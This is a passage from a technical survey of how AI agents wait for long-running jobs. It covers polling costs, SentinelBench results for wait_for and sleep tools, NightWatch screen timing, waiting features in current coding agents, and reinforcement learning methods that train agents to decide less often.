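and the cheapest interval is P = √(2cT ÷ w). For the 40-minute transfer, suppose a check costs 1 cent and each second of delay costs a tenth of a cent. The best interval is about 219 seconds, and the total cost is about 22 cents, half for checks and half for delay. Checking every ten seconds would cost about $2.40. A job four times as long needs an interval only twice as long.

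The formula assumes that every check takes the same amount of compute, but for a language model later checks usually take more. The model normally rereads its whole context at every step, including the results of earlier checks. If each check adds 100 tokens, the model reads a total of 5,500 tokens of results over ten checks and 505,000 over a hundred.

*The Agent Board* (2026) reports a 400-run simulation of this effect, with jobs lasting from ten minutes to 24 hours. An agent that polled and kept its whole history used 273 tokens on a ten-minute job and 152,025 on a 24-hour one, which is 557 times as many tokens for a job 144 times as long. An agent that polled without keeping its history used 11,881 tokens over 24 hours.

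In the paper's own design, an event wakes the agent. The agent writes a note about its task, a second model matches the finishing signal to the right note, and the agent resumes from there. This took about 920 tokens however long the job was, so polling used fewer tokens for the ten-minute job and the event-based design was worthwhile only for longer ones. Because the jobs were simulated, the results are better evidence about token use than about how often a real signal would go missing.

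### From an early monitoring agent to SentinelBench

In October 2025, Microsoft Research's *Tell me when* described SentinelStep, a workflow for agents that monitor something for hours or days. The agent guesses a polling interval from the task and adjusts it as it goes. For example, it would check for an email more often than for quarterly earnings. The software saves the agent's state after the first check and starts each later check from that state, so the context doesn't fill up with old results.

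In early tests, SentinelStep raised the success rate from 5.6% to 33.3% on one-hour tasks and from 5.6% to 38.9% on two-hour tasks. It made little difference on tasks of a minute or less, where agents already did well. These percentages match one, six and seven successes out of 18, so the sample may have been small. Agents still failed most of the long tasks. The results don't show whether the better polling interval or the saved state helped more.

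Several of the same researchers then built a larger test, *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026), with 100 tasks on ten imitation websites, including an email service, a calendar and a stock-trading site. A script changes each site over ten minutes, whatever the agent does. Emails arrive, share prices move and new songs appear. For most tasks, the researchers picked a random time between ten seconds and ten minutes for the event the agent is waiting for.

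In 38 passive tasks, the agent only has to notice the event and tell the user. For example, it might watch a stock and report when the price reaches $520. Another 42 tasks are active, so the agent must act to find the information or to respond to it. It might have to open each conversation to see whether a colleague has sent a file, or apply for a suitable job when one appears.

In the other 20 tasks, the event never happens, and the agent passes only if it is still watching at the end. Without these tasks, an agent could pass nearly all the passive tasks without watching anything, by always reporting the event after nine and a half minutes. But an agent that never reported anything would pass all 20, so these results are informative only alongside those from the tasks where the event does happen.

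The agent finishes by filling in a contact form, and the software then checks the site's database to see whether the agent did the task. The clock runs in real time, so the agent has to keep watching for as long as a person would.

### How wait_for compares pages

Maldaner and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 with low reasoning effort, the older GPT-4o, and Qwen 3.5 9B, a small model that can run locally. Each model used two versions of the same browser harness. One had a sleep tool that paused for however many seconds the agent chose. The other had a wait_for tool that took a condition in plain English and a maximum waiting time, such as "a new email to arrive" and 300 seconds.

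When the agent calls wait_for, the tool saves the text of the current page as a baseline. Every second, it takes a new copy and compares it with the baseline. If it finds a change that the model hasn't checked yet, it sends that change to the model to determine whether the condition is met. If a newsletter arrives while the agent is waiting for an email from Kevin Lee, the model returns "no" and the tool keeps checking the page.

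The tool waits at least ten seconds before it asks the model again. This gap doubles after each "no", up to a minute, so a busy page doesn't trigger constant questions. The tool also reloads the page after three minutes, and then at longer intervals of up to eight minutes, in case the page doesn't update by itself. When the maximum waiting time runs out, the tool reloads once more and asks the model about all the changes together.

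The table gives the results for GPT-5.4. The researchers repeated its test with the events spread over up to 40 minutes.

| GPT-5.4 | Success | Median cost per task | Median reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes, wait_for | 75% | $0.23 | 51.7 seconds |
| 10 minutes, sleep | 68% | $1.17 | 42.3 seconds |
| 40 minutes, wait_for | 69% | $0.48 | 54.8 seconds |
| 40 minutes, sleep | 56% | $4.65 | 38.9 seconds |

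The difference in cost grows with the length of the wait. At 40 minutes, the sleep version cost almost ten times as much, and its most expensive task cost $31.15. The difference in success is less certain. With 100 tasks, a gap of seven could easily be due to chance, and a gap of 13 is borderline.

The overall scores also hide a weakness of wait_for, which appears when the tasks are separated by type.

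| Model and tool | Passive | Active | Event never comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, wait_for | 92% | 50% | 95% |
| GPT-5.4, sleep | 76% | 60% | 70% |
| GPT-4o, wait_for | 63% | 12% | 95% |
| GPT-4o, sleep | 53% | 14% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, wait_for | 50% | 24% | 95% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, sleep | 39% | 36% | 95% |

All three models did better with wait_for on passive tasks and worse with it on active ones. With wait_for, GPT-5.4 succeeded on six more passive tasks and five more tasks in which the event never came, but on four fewer active ones. This is probably because the tool watches the text of one page, while the information in active tasks is often elsewhere. If a file appears only inside a conversation, for example, it may not show up in the list of conversations. The agent then has to wait a while and look for itself, so a harness should probably offer both tools.

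The way wait_for sets its baseline can also make it miss an event. Suppose the agent looks at the inbox, spends eight seconds reasoning and then calls the tool. An email that arrives during those eight seconds is already part of the baseline, so the tool won't report it as a change. The agent will find it only when the maximum waiting time runs out. Maldaner and colleagues found that agents with wait_for were slightly more likely to miss events than agents with sleep, although they didn't trace the cause. The tool could avoid this by testing the condition on the current page before it starts watching for changes.

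SentinelBench hardly tests short-lived events. Most of its conditions stay true once they are met, so a late check still succeeds. If the task were to buy a share during a brief dip in price, the minute-long gap between checks could make wait_for miss the dip.

### The tool and the model's patience

The sleep tool let an agent pause for as long as it wanted, but agents usually slept for only five to ten seconds at a time or didn't sleep at all. GPT-5.4 made a median of 19.5 tool calls per task with sleep and six with wait_for. Many of the extra calls came from the model's choices about whether and how long to sleep, since an agent that slept for a minute at a time would have made far fewer calls with the same tool.

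The wait_for tool helped by taking most of these choices away from the model, so the improvement isn't evidence that the model became more patient. The model no longer had to decide every few seconds whether to look again, but it still had to choose a maximum waiting time and decide what to do when that time ran out.

This may also explain why GPT-5.4 gave up less often with wait_for. On the 40-minute tasks, most failures with sleep happened because the agent quit before the event. In the 20 tasks where the event never came, GPT-5.4 with sleep sometimes submitted the form saying it had checked and found nothing. This was true, but the user had asked the agent to keep watching.

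Suppose the model has a 2% chance of quitting each time it gets control back. It would still be watching after five decisions about 90% of the time, but only about 67% of the time after 20 decisions. Nobody has measured this rate for GPT-5.4, but the example shows how a tool that returns control less often can reduce early quitting without changing the model.

The prompt may also have encouraged quitting. *SentinelBench, a Benchmark for Long-Running Monitoring Agents*, a shorter account of the work, quotes the instruction to submit the form "Once the necessary conditions are met and/or sufficient actions are taken". An agent could reasonably decide that a dozen checks were sufficient. Agents with either tool got this instruction, but those with sleep had more chances to act on it.

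To separate the effect of the tool from that of the model's patience, researchers could add a third version in which every sleep lasts at least a minute. If this version cost about as much as wait_for and the agent quit about as rarely, the main benefit of wait_for would be that it returns control to the agent less often. If wait_for still did better, its page comparisons would account for more of its benefit.

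GPT-5.4 probably reacted more slowly with wait_for because the gap between questions kept growing. But even with sleeps of five to ten seconds, it took about 40 seconds to react, so it spent most of that time reasoning, acting and filling in the form. GPT-4o and Qwen reacted about twice as fast with wait_for as with sleep. An extra 16 seconds hardly matters when an agent is watching for a new research paper, but it could matter a great deal when the agent is watching a hospital's servers.

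### Learning how long a job takes

When a job gives no sign of progress, a sleep tool works well only if the agent can estimate how long to sleep. She and colleagues, who devised the simulated database restart described earlier, tested whether models can learn to do this from their own past attempts. The agent had to keep a separate estimate for each of three cluster tasks: a software update that took 35 seconds on average, the 45-second restart, and a 55-second cluster expansion.

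Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-next-80B each played 12 episodes. Every episode began with the job already running, and the agent could only sleep or check. The prompt included summaries of earlier episodes, listing the command, how long the agent slept and how many times it checked. The models' weights never changed, so any improvement had to come from in-context learning, that is, from the text in the prompt.

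The researchers used the score described earlier, which multiplies the number of checks by a penalty for lateness, so a lower score is better. For a restart that takes exactly 45 seconds, sleeping for 60 seconds and checking once scores about 1.40, while checking every ten seconds scores about 5.59.

A second check at least doubles the score, where lower is better, while a single check doubles it only if it comes 31 seconds late. So when a restart takes 45 seconds on average and the agent is unsure how long this one will take, it should sleep well past 45 seconds.

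Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 started with long sleeps and shortened them over the episodes. GPT-5.1 chose close to the right durations from the start and changed them little. Qwen slept for 60 seconds every time and still got competitive scores. For jobs that take exactly their average time, a 60-second sleep scores 2.04 on the update, 1.40 on the restart and 1.10 on the expansion.

A fixed sleep performed this well because the three tasks were so similar and the simulation kept their durations within limits. Without those limits, nearly a third of the expansions would have taken more than 60 seconds. The experiment would have been a harder test of learning if one job had taken ten seconds and another ten minutes.

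The prompt also told the agent to start with a cautious guess, aim for a single check, and then try a sleep slightly shorter (for example, by 10 to 20%) than the last successful one. The shrinking sleeps therefore show that models can follow this procedure for several commands at once, but not that they would invent it. She and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Researchers could test whether models would invent the procedure by giving them the same history without the instructions.

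A longer run with another model, Kimi K2, shows how the procedure can go wrong. The model first guessed 60 seconds for the expansion, 90 for the restart and 120 for the update. She and colleagues present its reasoning as evidence that a model can estimate a delay from the meaning of a command. All three guesses were long enough to be fairly safe, but the true averages were in the reverse order.

By episode 21, the model had shortened its sleep for the restart from 90 seconds to 45. The system had not changed, but in episode 24 the model took its own shorter sleeps as evidence that the system had become faster, and it planned to sleep for 40 seconds.

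The history made this mistake easy because it recorded how long the agent slept, not when the restart finished. If an agent sleeps for 45 seconds and finds the restart complete, it learns only that the restart took 45 seconds or less. Under the paper's model of restart times, and ignoring the simulation's limits, about two-thirds of restarts take longer than 40 seconds. An agent that shortens its sleep after every success will eventually check too early.

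The harness could prevent this by reporting the actual finishing time along with the status. The agent could then choose a sleep long enough for, say, nine out of ten past restarts, which is about 58 seconds for this restart. It would have no reason to shorten the sleep unless the recorded times became shorter.

A simple program could do this calculation, but she and her colleagues argue that a language model can do better because it can take the details of a command into account. The same command may download a small software package or a huge one, so an average of past times would be wrong for both. A model could recognise the difference or look up the file size. This is a good reason to involve the model, but the experiment didn't test it, since each kind of task always used the same command.

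The agent also needs to know how much time its own reasoning takes. One study found that a model sometimes reasoned for so long that the job could finish before the model had decided how long to sleep. Including the current time and the job's start time in every tool result would let the agent subtract the time already spent from the job's expected duration. Researchers have also begun to train models to choose how long to wait, which doesn't depend on a history in the prompt.

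### Waiting for a screen to settle

Agents that operate a computer through screenshots also have to wait after each click for the page to load before they look again. Developers usually set a fixed pause. In the official scripts for OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, this pause ranges from zero to ten seconds.

*Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes three timing errors. A premature observation shows the agent a screen that is still changing. A late observation leaves the agent idle after the screen is ready. A stale action was right for the screen the agent saw but is wrong for the current one. In one colour-matching game, an agent decided to click on a cyan square but took 5.8 seconds to produce the click. The squares moved in that time, so the click would have hit an orange one.

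The researchers define the time wasted in each step as

wasted time = idle time + c × (premature observations + stale actions)

where c is the time a spoiled step costs. A longer pause prevents premature observations but increases idle time, so no fixed pause suits every click.

The NightWatch system adds a second, much smaller model that checks the screen ten times a second. This model answers questions from a fixed list of 16, such as whether the screen is still loading or a new dialog has appeared. Ordinary code then compares the answers with thresholds. If an error message appears while the main agent is reasoning, the code interrupts the agent and shows it the new screen. If the target of a click has moved, the code cancels the click. After an action, the code wakes the agent as soon as the screen has settled.

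A screen that has stopped moving may not have finished loading, since pages often pause halfway. The researchers therefore trained the small model on recordings, labelling a moment as settled only if the screen stayed still for a set period afterwards. The same approach could help with server jobs, where a quiet log may mean the job has finished or is between stages.

The table compares NightWatch with fixed pauses on 100 OSWorld tasks. The main agent was MiMo-V2.6-Flash, and it attempted each task three times.

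| | Fixed pauses | NightWatch |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 66.3% | 68.0% |
| Time per task, excluding the agent's reasoning | 197 seconds | 133 seconds |
| Total time per task | 666 seconds | 615 seconds |
| Steps with a premature observation | 9.6% | 2.6% |
| Steps with a stale action | 17.4% | 8.3% |

NightWatch cut the time spent outside reasoning by a third, but total time by only 8%, because the agent spends most of its time reasoning. The difference in success is well within the variation between runs. In a separate comparison, a simpler version that woke the agent whenever the pixels stopped changing spent 180 seconds per task outside reasoning, compared with 113 for NightWatch. Judging whether the pixels would stay still therefore accounted for much of the saving.

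Better timing should matter more on pages that keep changing. On 49 such tasks from another benchmark, DynaCU-Bench, NightWatch raised MiMo's success rate from 39.5% with fixed pauses to 44.2%, but it made no difference with a smaller agent. The gain with MiMo is uncertain because the fixed-pause method scored 33.3% when the researchers rebuilt it in their own software. The two fixed-pause results differ by 6.2 points, which is more than NightWatch's apparent gain of 4.7 points.

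Su and colleagues also point out that NightWatch can't help when a screen changes faster than the agent can reason, because every observation is out of date by the time the agent acts. Its questions about screens are also general. It can detect when an inbox has finished loading but doesn't check whether the right email has arrived, whereas wait_for does. An agent could use NightWatch in the seconds after each click and wait_for during long waits.

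### Waiting tools in current coding agents

Coding agents now include several of these designs. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, waits up to two minutes for a command by default and can request up to ten, according to its *Tools reference*. It can also run a long command in the background while it does other work.

If an ordinary command reaches its time limit, Claude Code normally moves it to the background and leaves it running. The agent gets a message with the task's identifier and the location of its output. Without this message, an agent might see only a timeout, assume the command had failed, and run it again. But Claude Code stops commands that begin with "sleep" when they reach the limit, so with the default settings, an agent can't wait 40 minutes with a single sleep command.

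For longer waits, Claude Code has a tool called Monitor, which lets the agent watch something without keeping its turn open in a sleep loop (Anthropic, 2026). The agent writes a small script that runs in the background, and each line the script prints reaches the agent as a new message. The script may still poll, but it uses no tokens until it prints something. Monitor can also connect directly to a server that sends events, so nothing has to poll.

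The agent can also schedule when it will next run. Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule* describes the /loop command, which repeats a prompt at a fixed interval or lets the model choose each delay, from one minute to one hour. The model chooses short delays when a build is nearly finished and longer ones when nothing is happening. If it neither schedules another check nor ends the loop, the software wakes it once more about 20 minutes later. Recurring tasks expire after seven days, so an abandoned loop can't run forever.

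These schedules aren't precise. A task runs only while Claude Code is open and idle, and if the agent is busy through several scheduled checks, it gets only one check afterwards. The software also delays tasks on a fixed schedule by up to half their interval, so that many users' agents don't all start at once. A check due every ten minutes may come up to five minutes late. That delay is fine when waiting for a code review but far too long for a 45-second restart.

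OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also has scheduled wake-ups. According to OpenAI's *Automations*, each wake-up can either return to an existing conversation or start a new one. Returning to a conversation keeps the context, which is useful when the agent is checking a long-running command, but the context can grow with every check. Starting a new conversation avoids this growth but loses anything that isn't in the prompt or saved elsewhere. OpenAI advises users to state in the prompt what the agent should do at each wake-up and when it should stop.

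Codex can also wait for output from a command in a background terminal. OpenAI's *Sample Configuration* limits each of these waits to five minutes by default, so a silent 40-minute transfer would need at least eight waits. In *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user complained that Codex could not suspend its turn while an outside process ran, so it had to keep polling or stop and rely on the user to send another message. The user proposed a command that would wait up to two hours for a signal, such as the appearance of a file.

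For the 40-minute transfer, a background script that reports the result uses less compute than repeated checks by the model. The script should report failure as well as success, because an agent that is told only about success can't tell a crashed transfer from a slow one. The agent also needs a deadline, in case the script itself crashes.

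## Training a policy to wait by reinforcement learning

A wait tool helps only if the agent uses it well. In SentinelBench, agents with a sleep tool usually slept for five to ten seconds, though they could have slept for minutes. Reinforcement learning can change this habit by rewarding an agent for checking less often. *Let it Cook* (Watson et al.) used reinforcement learning to train small agents to wait in seven simulated tasks, such as cooking soup and playing Pong. The closest work on language models trains them to use a time limit, which is a different skill from waiting.

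### A decision process with a wait action

Watson and colleagues start with an ordinary Markov decision process and designate one action as the wait action, such as standing still in a kitchen or holding the paddle still in Pong. The agent can wait for a single step and then observe again, or choose from a fixed set of longer durations, such as 5 and 15 steps. If it chooses 15, it repeats the wait action 15 times and observes nothing until the end.

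In the kitchen, this gives the agent eight options at each decision. It can move in four directions, pick up or put down an object, stand still for one step, or commit to one of the two longer waits.

The agent in the kitchen sees the current state whenever it looks, whereas the wait agent in Walsh and colleagues' maze received its observations late. The kitchen agent pauses because looking during the next few steps would not change what it does.

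### Task reward first, fewer decisions second

Each episode produces a total task reward and a total waiting reward. In most of the tasks, the task reward is −1 per step until the agent reaches its goal. The waiting reward is −1 per decision. The method compares policies lexicographically, so a policy is better if it has a higher expected task reward, or if it has the same expected task reward and makes fewer decisions.

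Each decision, including a decision to wait, carries a penalty of 1. Fifteen single-step waits therefore add up to a penalty of 15, while one 15-step wait adds only 1, so training favors long waits whenever they do no harm.

The more usual approach combines the two totals into one:

combined reward = task reward − weight × number of decisions

The designer then has to choose the weight, and a poor choice changes what the agent does. Suppose a soup needs 18 more steps and the agent has nothing else to do. One 15-step wait and three single steps take 18 steps and four decisions. A 15-step wait followed by a 5-step wait takes 20 steps and two decisions. If the weight is above 1, the agent will choose the second plan and serve the soup two steps late, which it would never do under the two-part objective.

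A larger weight can stop the agent from doing the task. In MountainCar, a car must rock back and forth in a valley to build up enough speed to climb out. An agent with ordinary training needs about 103 steps and makes a decision at each one. An agent that does nothing reaches the limit of 200 steps after only ten decisions, because the longest wait is 20 steps. Doing nothing therefore gets a higher total reward than climbing out once the weight is above about 1.04. When Watson and colleagues trained agents with a weight of 2, none of them climbed out. The step limit contributed to this by capping the penalty for failing.

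### How the algorithm learns

The algorithm is a version of Q-learning, a standard method that stores an estimate of future reward for every combination of state and action. It uses two tables, one for task reward and one for waiting reward, and both include the longer waits as well as the ordinary actions. Training repeats the following steps.

1. The agent observes the state.
2. With a probability of 5%, it explores by picking an option at random. Otherwise, it finds the highest value for this state in the task table and keeps every option within 0.001 of that value.
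3. Among the options it has kept, it chooses the one with the highest value in the waiting table.
4. If it has chosen a longer wait, the environment runs for that many steps and the program adds up the task rewards. Otherwise, the environment runs for one step.
5. The program records a waiting reward of −1, however long the wait was.
6. In each table, the program moves the estimate for the chosen option a tenth of the way towards a target:

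task target = task reward collected + highest task value in the new state

waiting target = −1 + waiting value of the option the agent would choose in the new state

The second target uses the option that the agent would choose. If it used the highest waiting value instead, the estimate would be based on long waits that the agent would reject because they harm the task. The program makes no updates for the individual steps inside a long wait, because the agent made no decision there. It also uses no discounting, so a step of waiting counts the same wherever it falls in the episode.

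Suppose the agent is holding a dish and the soup will be ready in five steps. The agent then needs four actions to collect and serve it. The correct values are as follows.

| Option | Task value | Waiting value |
|---|---|---|
| Wait 1 step | −9 | −9 |
| Wait 5 steps | −9 | −5 |
| Wait 15 steps | −19 | −5 |

The 15-step wait is ruled out because it would delay the soup by ten steps. The other two waits earn the same task reward, but the 5-step wait ranks higher in the waiting table because it leads to five decisions in total instead of nine.

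Early in training, the estimates are wrong. Suppose the tables contain −8 and −4 for the 5-step wait. The agent waits, receives a task reward of −5, and reaches a state where both values are −4. The targets are then −9 and −5, so the estimates move to −8.1 and −4.1.

The tolerance of 0.001 is necessary because learned values are rarely exact. If the task table contained −9.0000 for the single step and −9.0004 for the 5-step wait, a strict comparison would choose the single step, and the waiting table would never be used. But a tolerance of 10 would also treat the 15-step wait as a tie. The tolerance is in the same units as the task reward, so a designer who rescales the reward must also rescale the tolerance.

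In tasks with continuous states, such as Pong, two small neural networks replace the tables.

### Adding waits to a trained policy

A developer who already has a good policy can add waiting without retraining it. Watson and colleagues do this by using the same algorithm to train a second policy, called a wrapper. At each point, the wrapper decides whether to wait or let the original policy act for one step.

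The wrapper often learns faster than an agent that learns to play and wait at the same time, because it has fewer options to explore. It was faster in every task except MountainCar. In Pong, its performance levelled off after about 250,000 training steps, compared with more than 600,000 for the other agent. This approach could be useful for large robot policies that are expensive to retrain.

The disadvantage is that the wrapper keeps the original policy's way of doing the task. In the kitchen, the original policy was handwritten. It stood idle while the soup cooked and took 53 steps to serve it. The wrapper turned 15 of the idle steps into a single wait, but the soup still took 53 steps, while an agent trained from scratch needed 33.

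### Results in seven tasks

Four of the tasks involve food or drink. In Cook, the agent puts three onions in a pot, waits 18 steps for the soup to cook, and serves it. In CookLonger, the soup takes 36 steps to cook, and in CookTwice, the agent must make two soups. In Coffee, a machine takes 8 steps to heat up and 18 to brew, and the agent must also collect cream and sugar. The other three tasks are Pong, MountainCar, and CartPole. In Pong, the agent tries to win one point quickly, and in CartPole, it balances a pole on a cart for up to 200 steps. Fewer steps are better in every task except CartPole, where more are better.

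The table shows averages over ten training runs.

| Task | Steps, ordinary training | Steps, trained to wait | Decisions, trained to wait | Steps, wrapper | Decisions, wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cook | 33.0 | 33.0 | 25.0 | 53.0 | 39.0 |
| CookLonger | 51.0 | 51.0 | 33.8 | 71.0 | 40.2 |
| CookTwice | 69.0 | 69.0 | 64.2 | 109.0 | 81.0 |
| Coffee | 44.8 | 45.5 | 45.1 | 54.0 | 36.0 |
| Pong | 94.0 | 94.4 | 46.9 | 94.4 | 30.5 |
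| CartPole | 199.7 | 200.0 | 99.8 | 200.0 | 55.4 |
| MountainCar | 102.8 | 103.6 | 97.5 | 101.5 | 95.7 |

Learning to wait had almost no effect on the agents' performance on the tasks. Savings were largest in Pong and CartPole, where the wrapped policies waited well over half of the time. Both tasks have long stretches in which nothing needs correcting, such as when the ball in Pong is moving away from the agent's paddle.

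In Cook, the agent takes two 5-step waits rather than the 15-step wait, because it uses part of the soup's cooking time to fetch the dish. Any policy with a 15-step wait needs at least 37 steps to serve the soup, four more than the best policy. In Coffee, the agent hardly waits at all, since it fetches the sugar while the coffee brews. The amount of waiting is therefore a poor measure of skill, because an agent that waits less can be better.

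The researchers also showed how another program could run during a wait. Their wrapped coffee policy had a 15-step pause during brewing, so they inserted a handwritten routine that fetched the sugar and returned to the same spot. This cut the task from 54 steps to 45, about the same as ordinary reinforcement learning. The routine for cream didn't fit into the 5-step pause while the machine heated. This approach also needs an accurate estimate of how long the second job will take, and the second job must not disturb the first.

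In MountainCar, even short waits slow the climb, so the trained agent made a decision on 94% of its steps. This result is a useful check on the method, because an algorithm that simply encouraged waiting would have slowed the car.

Agents rarely waited when they had the option but no reason to prefer it. With a weight of zero, they had the same long waits available but still made about 84 decisions in 94 steps of Pong and 181 in 200 steps of CartPole. The agents with a sleep tool in SentinelBench may have had a similar problem, since their instructions gave them no reason to check less often.

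The evidence that the two-part objective is better than a weighted one is weaker. A weight of 0.1 gave about the same results as the two-part objective in all seven tasks, probably because the tasks all use rewards of one point per step. In Pong, a weight of 1 did better than the two-part objective, with 26.5 decisions instead of 46.9 and no real loss of speed. The main advantage of the two-part objective is that the designer doesn't have to test a range of weights for each new task.

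### When the agent can't see the countdown

In the kitchen and coffee tasks, the agent can see how many steps remain before the soup or coffee is ready. It has to learn how long to wait given that number, but it doesn't have to estimate how long anything takes. Watson and colleagues expect the method to work well only when the agent can see everything relevant. If a soup that had just started cooking looked the same as one that was nearly done, the agent couldn't learn when to wait. They suggest giving the agent a memory so it can track time itself.

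A database restart has no countdown. An agent with memory could work out how long the restart has been running, but not exactly when it will end.

This uncertainty also creates a problem for the objective. Suppose the restart could finish at any second between 30 and 60, and each second of delay lowers the task reward. The agent would sleep for 30 seconds and then check every second, because waiting longer between checks risks noticing late that the restart has finished. The preference for fewer checks doesn't prevent this, because it only decides between policies with equal task reward. The designer has to penalize each check or increase the tolerance for delay, and either option requires choosing a number again.

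The agent also can't end a long wait early. If the kitchen caught fire two steps into a 15-step wait, it would stand still for another 13. *Engagement Process* (Li, Cao et al., 2026) proposes a model that could represent such interruptions, because it treats actions and observations as separate streams of events that don't have to alternate. The paper's experiments include language-model agents.

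Watson and colleagues trained small networks rather than a language model. Their largest policies had two layers of 256 units, and each kitchen agent trained for 10 million steps. Running that many steps with a language model choosing the actions would be very expensive.

### Earlier ways to decide less often

The idea of committing to more than one step at a time is much older. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, introduced options, policies that an agent follows for a period before it chooses again. An option has three parts: the states in which it can start, a rule for acting while it runs, and a condition for ending. "Wait 15 steps" is a simple option. "Wait until the status is done" is also an option, but it requires checking the status repeatedly, as the wait_for tool does.

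Agents that learn their own options tend to make them too short. Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, found that without a penalty, the options in their Atari agents soon lasted only one step each. They therefore charged a deliberation cost whenever the agent switched options. The agent then learns to end an option only if choosing again is better than continuing by more than this cost. With an option that has a constant chance of continuing,

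average cost per step = (1 − discount factor × chance of continuing) × deliberation cost

With a discount factor of 0.99, an option that always ends after one step incurs the full penalty at every step, while one with a 90% chance of continuing incurs about 11% as much.

In Amidar, a game played on a grid of paths, the agent with a deliberation cost kept the same option along a path and switched mainly at intersections. A cost of 0.02 raised its score from 512 to 880. But when the agent also accounted for future switching costs, it scored only 285 with the same cost. This sensitivity is a good argument for an objective without a weight. *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (2026) keeps the cost but learns a separate value for each state and option, so the designer doesn't have to fix one in advance.

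*TempoRL* (Biedenkapp, Rajan and colleagues, 2021) lets the agent commit to repeating any action, including waiting, for several steps. One policy chooses the action, and a second takes that action as input and chooses how many steps to repeat it for. The agent observes every step during training, so one five-step repetition provides 15 training examples, with five lasting one step, four lasting two steps, and so on.

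With this method, the agent learned to reach the goal reliably in a small grid with a cliff about 12 times as fast as with ordinary Q-learning. It also averaged 5.2 decisions per episode, compared with 27.9 for Q-learning. But after about 6,000 of the 10,000 training episodes, the number of decisions began to rise. By then, several durations had the same estimated value, and the program broke ties at random. Watson and colleagues' waiting table solves this problem by choosing the duration that leads to the fewest decisions.

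The agents in Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Timing as an Action*, can't observe the steps in between, even during training. Their example is a doctor who prescribes a treatment and sets a date for the next appointment. The agent chooses both an action and a delay, and then receives

reward = discounted rewards during the delay − fixed cost of the interaction

Learning is harder because every possible delay adds another version of each action. If the agent can wait up to a day in one-minute intervals, it has 1,440 times as many choices. Zhou and colleagues reduce the learning required by estimating only what happens in one step and calculating what happens over longer delays from that. If a patient has a 10% chance of recovering each day, the chance of recovery within ten days is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Data from a three-day delay therefore also improves the estimates for one-day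 and ten-day delays.

After 200 episodes in a windy grid, this method averaged a reward of about 8,150. A method that learned each delay separately averaged 7,690, and one that learned no model of the environment averaged 396. In a simulation of a chronic disease, the first two methods scored nearly the same. The calculation could help an agent that waits for servers, but only if the chance of finishing in the next step depends on nothing except the current state. A restart that has already run for 40 seconds is more likely to finish in the next second than one that has just begun, so the state would have to include the elapsed time.

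A related line of work penalizes the agent for taking measurements rather than for making decisions. In *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization* (Bellinger, Coles and colleagues, 2020), the agent learns to predict the next state while it learns the task, and gradually replaces measurements with predictions. *Scientific Discovery and the Cost of Measurement* (2021) describes a CartPole agent that learned to measure only when necessary once each measurement carried a 0.3-point penalty. If it had balanced the pole for 200 steps and measured at every step, it would have scored 140 points out of 200.

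These agents still choose an action at every step, even when they don't measure. *Dynamic Observation Policies in Observation Cost-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Bellinger, Crowley and Tamblyn, 2023) combines the two savings in an agent that picks an action and the number of times to repeat it before measuring again. In CartPole, it measured on 44% of steps, compared with 73% for an agent that chose at every step whether to measure. In a lunar landing task, the figures were 39% and 75%. In Acrobot, where the agent swings a jointed arm above a line, it measured on 69% of steps, compared with 49% for the other agent, but finished sooner.

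In CartPole, the agent earned 1.1 points for each step without a measurement and 1 point for each step with one. The researchers warn that if the reward for skipping measurements is too large, an agent may never measure and may fail at the task. *Reinforcement Learning with Action-Triggered Observations* (2025) provides theory for a more general case, in which each action affects the chance that the agent sees the state afterwards. The agent then has to choose some actions partly for what they will reveal.

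### Training language models to use a time limit

None of these methods trained a language model. *Timely Machine*, Ma and colleagues' comparison of models under clock limits, did train one. Its method, Timely-RL, teaches the model to fit its work into a given number of seconds.

The reward for a reasoning problem depends on the answer and the time taken:

late answer: 0

wrong answer on time: 0.1

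correct answer on time: 0.6 + 0.4 × sin(90° × share of time used)

A correct answer therefore earns 0.66 after a tenth of the time, 0.88 after half, and 1.00 at the deadline. The sine curve flattens towards the end, so using the last tenth of the time adds only 0.005. A straight line would add 0.04, which gives the model more reason to risk being late. At three-quarters of the usual time, the sine version finished 53.3% of problems on time on AIME, a set of hard competition problems, while the straight-line version finished 33.3%. On MATH, which is easier, the straight-line version did slightly better, with 60% compared with 56%.

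The 8-billion-parameter model first learned to imitate larger models. Its training data included a million reasoning examples in which a larger model had used a timer, the opening 50 steps of text adventure games, and a collection of data science problems. The model then trained by reinforcement learning with a version of GRPO, making eight attempts at each task. The timer ran at randomly varied speeds to imitate different computers, so the model had to read the clock and couldn't judge time by the length of its own text.

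The Timely-Eval benchmark covers reasoning problems, four text games and four machine learning tasks. For reasoning problems, the time limit is a multiple of the time the same model takes without a limit. The next table shows how often different versions of the model finished within three-quarters of that time.

| Training | AIME | GPQA Diamond (science questions) | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 30.0% | 36.0% | 48.0% |
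| Imitation only | 46.7% | 48.0% | 56.0% |
| Imitation, then ordinary GRPO | 33.3% | 46.0% | 48.0% |
| Imitation, then Timely-RL | 53.3% | 52.0% | 56.0% |

Most of the improvement came from imitation. Timely-RL added nothing on MATH, and its gain on AIME equals two problems out of 30. Its clearest benefit was avoiding the losses caused by ordinary GRPO, which rewarded correct answers regardless of time. A developer who teaches an agent to wait and then trains it further on accuracy alone could lose the waiting behaviour in the same way.

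DeepSeek-V3.2 checked the timer on every AIME problem but still finished only a third of them within the limit. The trained model wrote noticeably longer reasoning when it had more time, whereas the length of the ordinary Qwen models' reasoning changed little.

Across all time limits, the trained model answered 78.0% of MATH problems correctly, compared with 71.2% for the original. It improved much more in other areas. Its average score in the game *Zork* rose from 2.3 to 27.5, and its accuracy at identifying leaves rose from 32.0% to 93.9%. But all four test games were among the 16 training games, and the four machine learning tasks appear to have been used in training too. These results therefore don't show that the model learned to manage time in unfamiliar tasks.

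### Spending time and letting it pass

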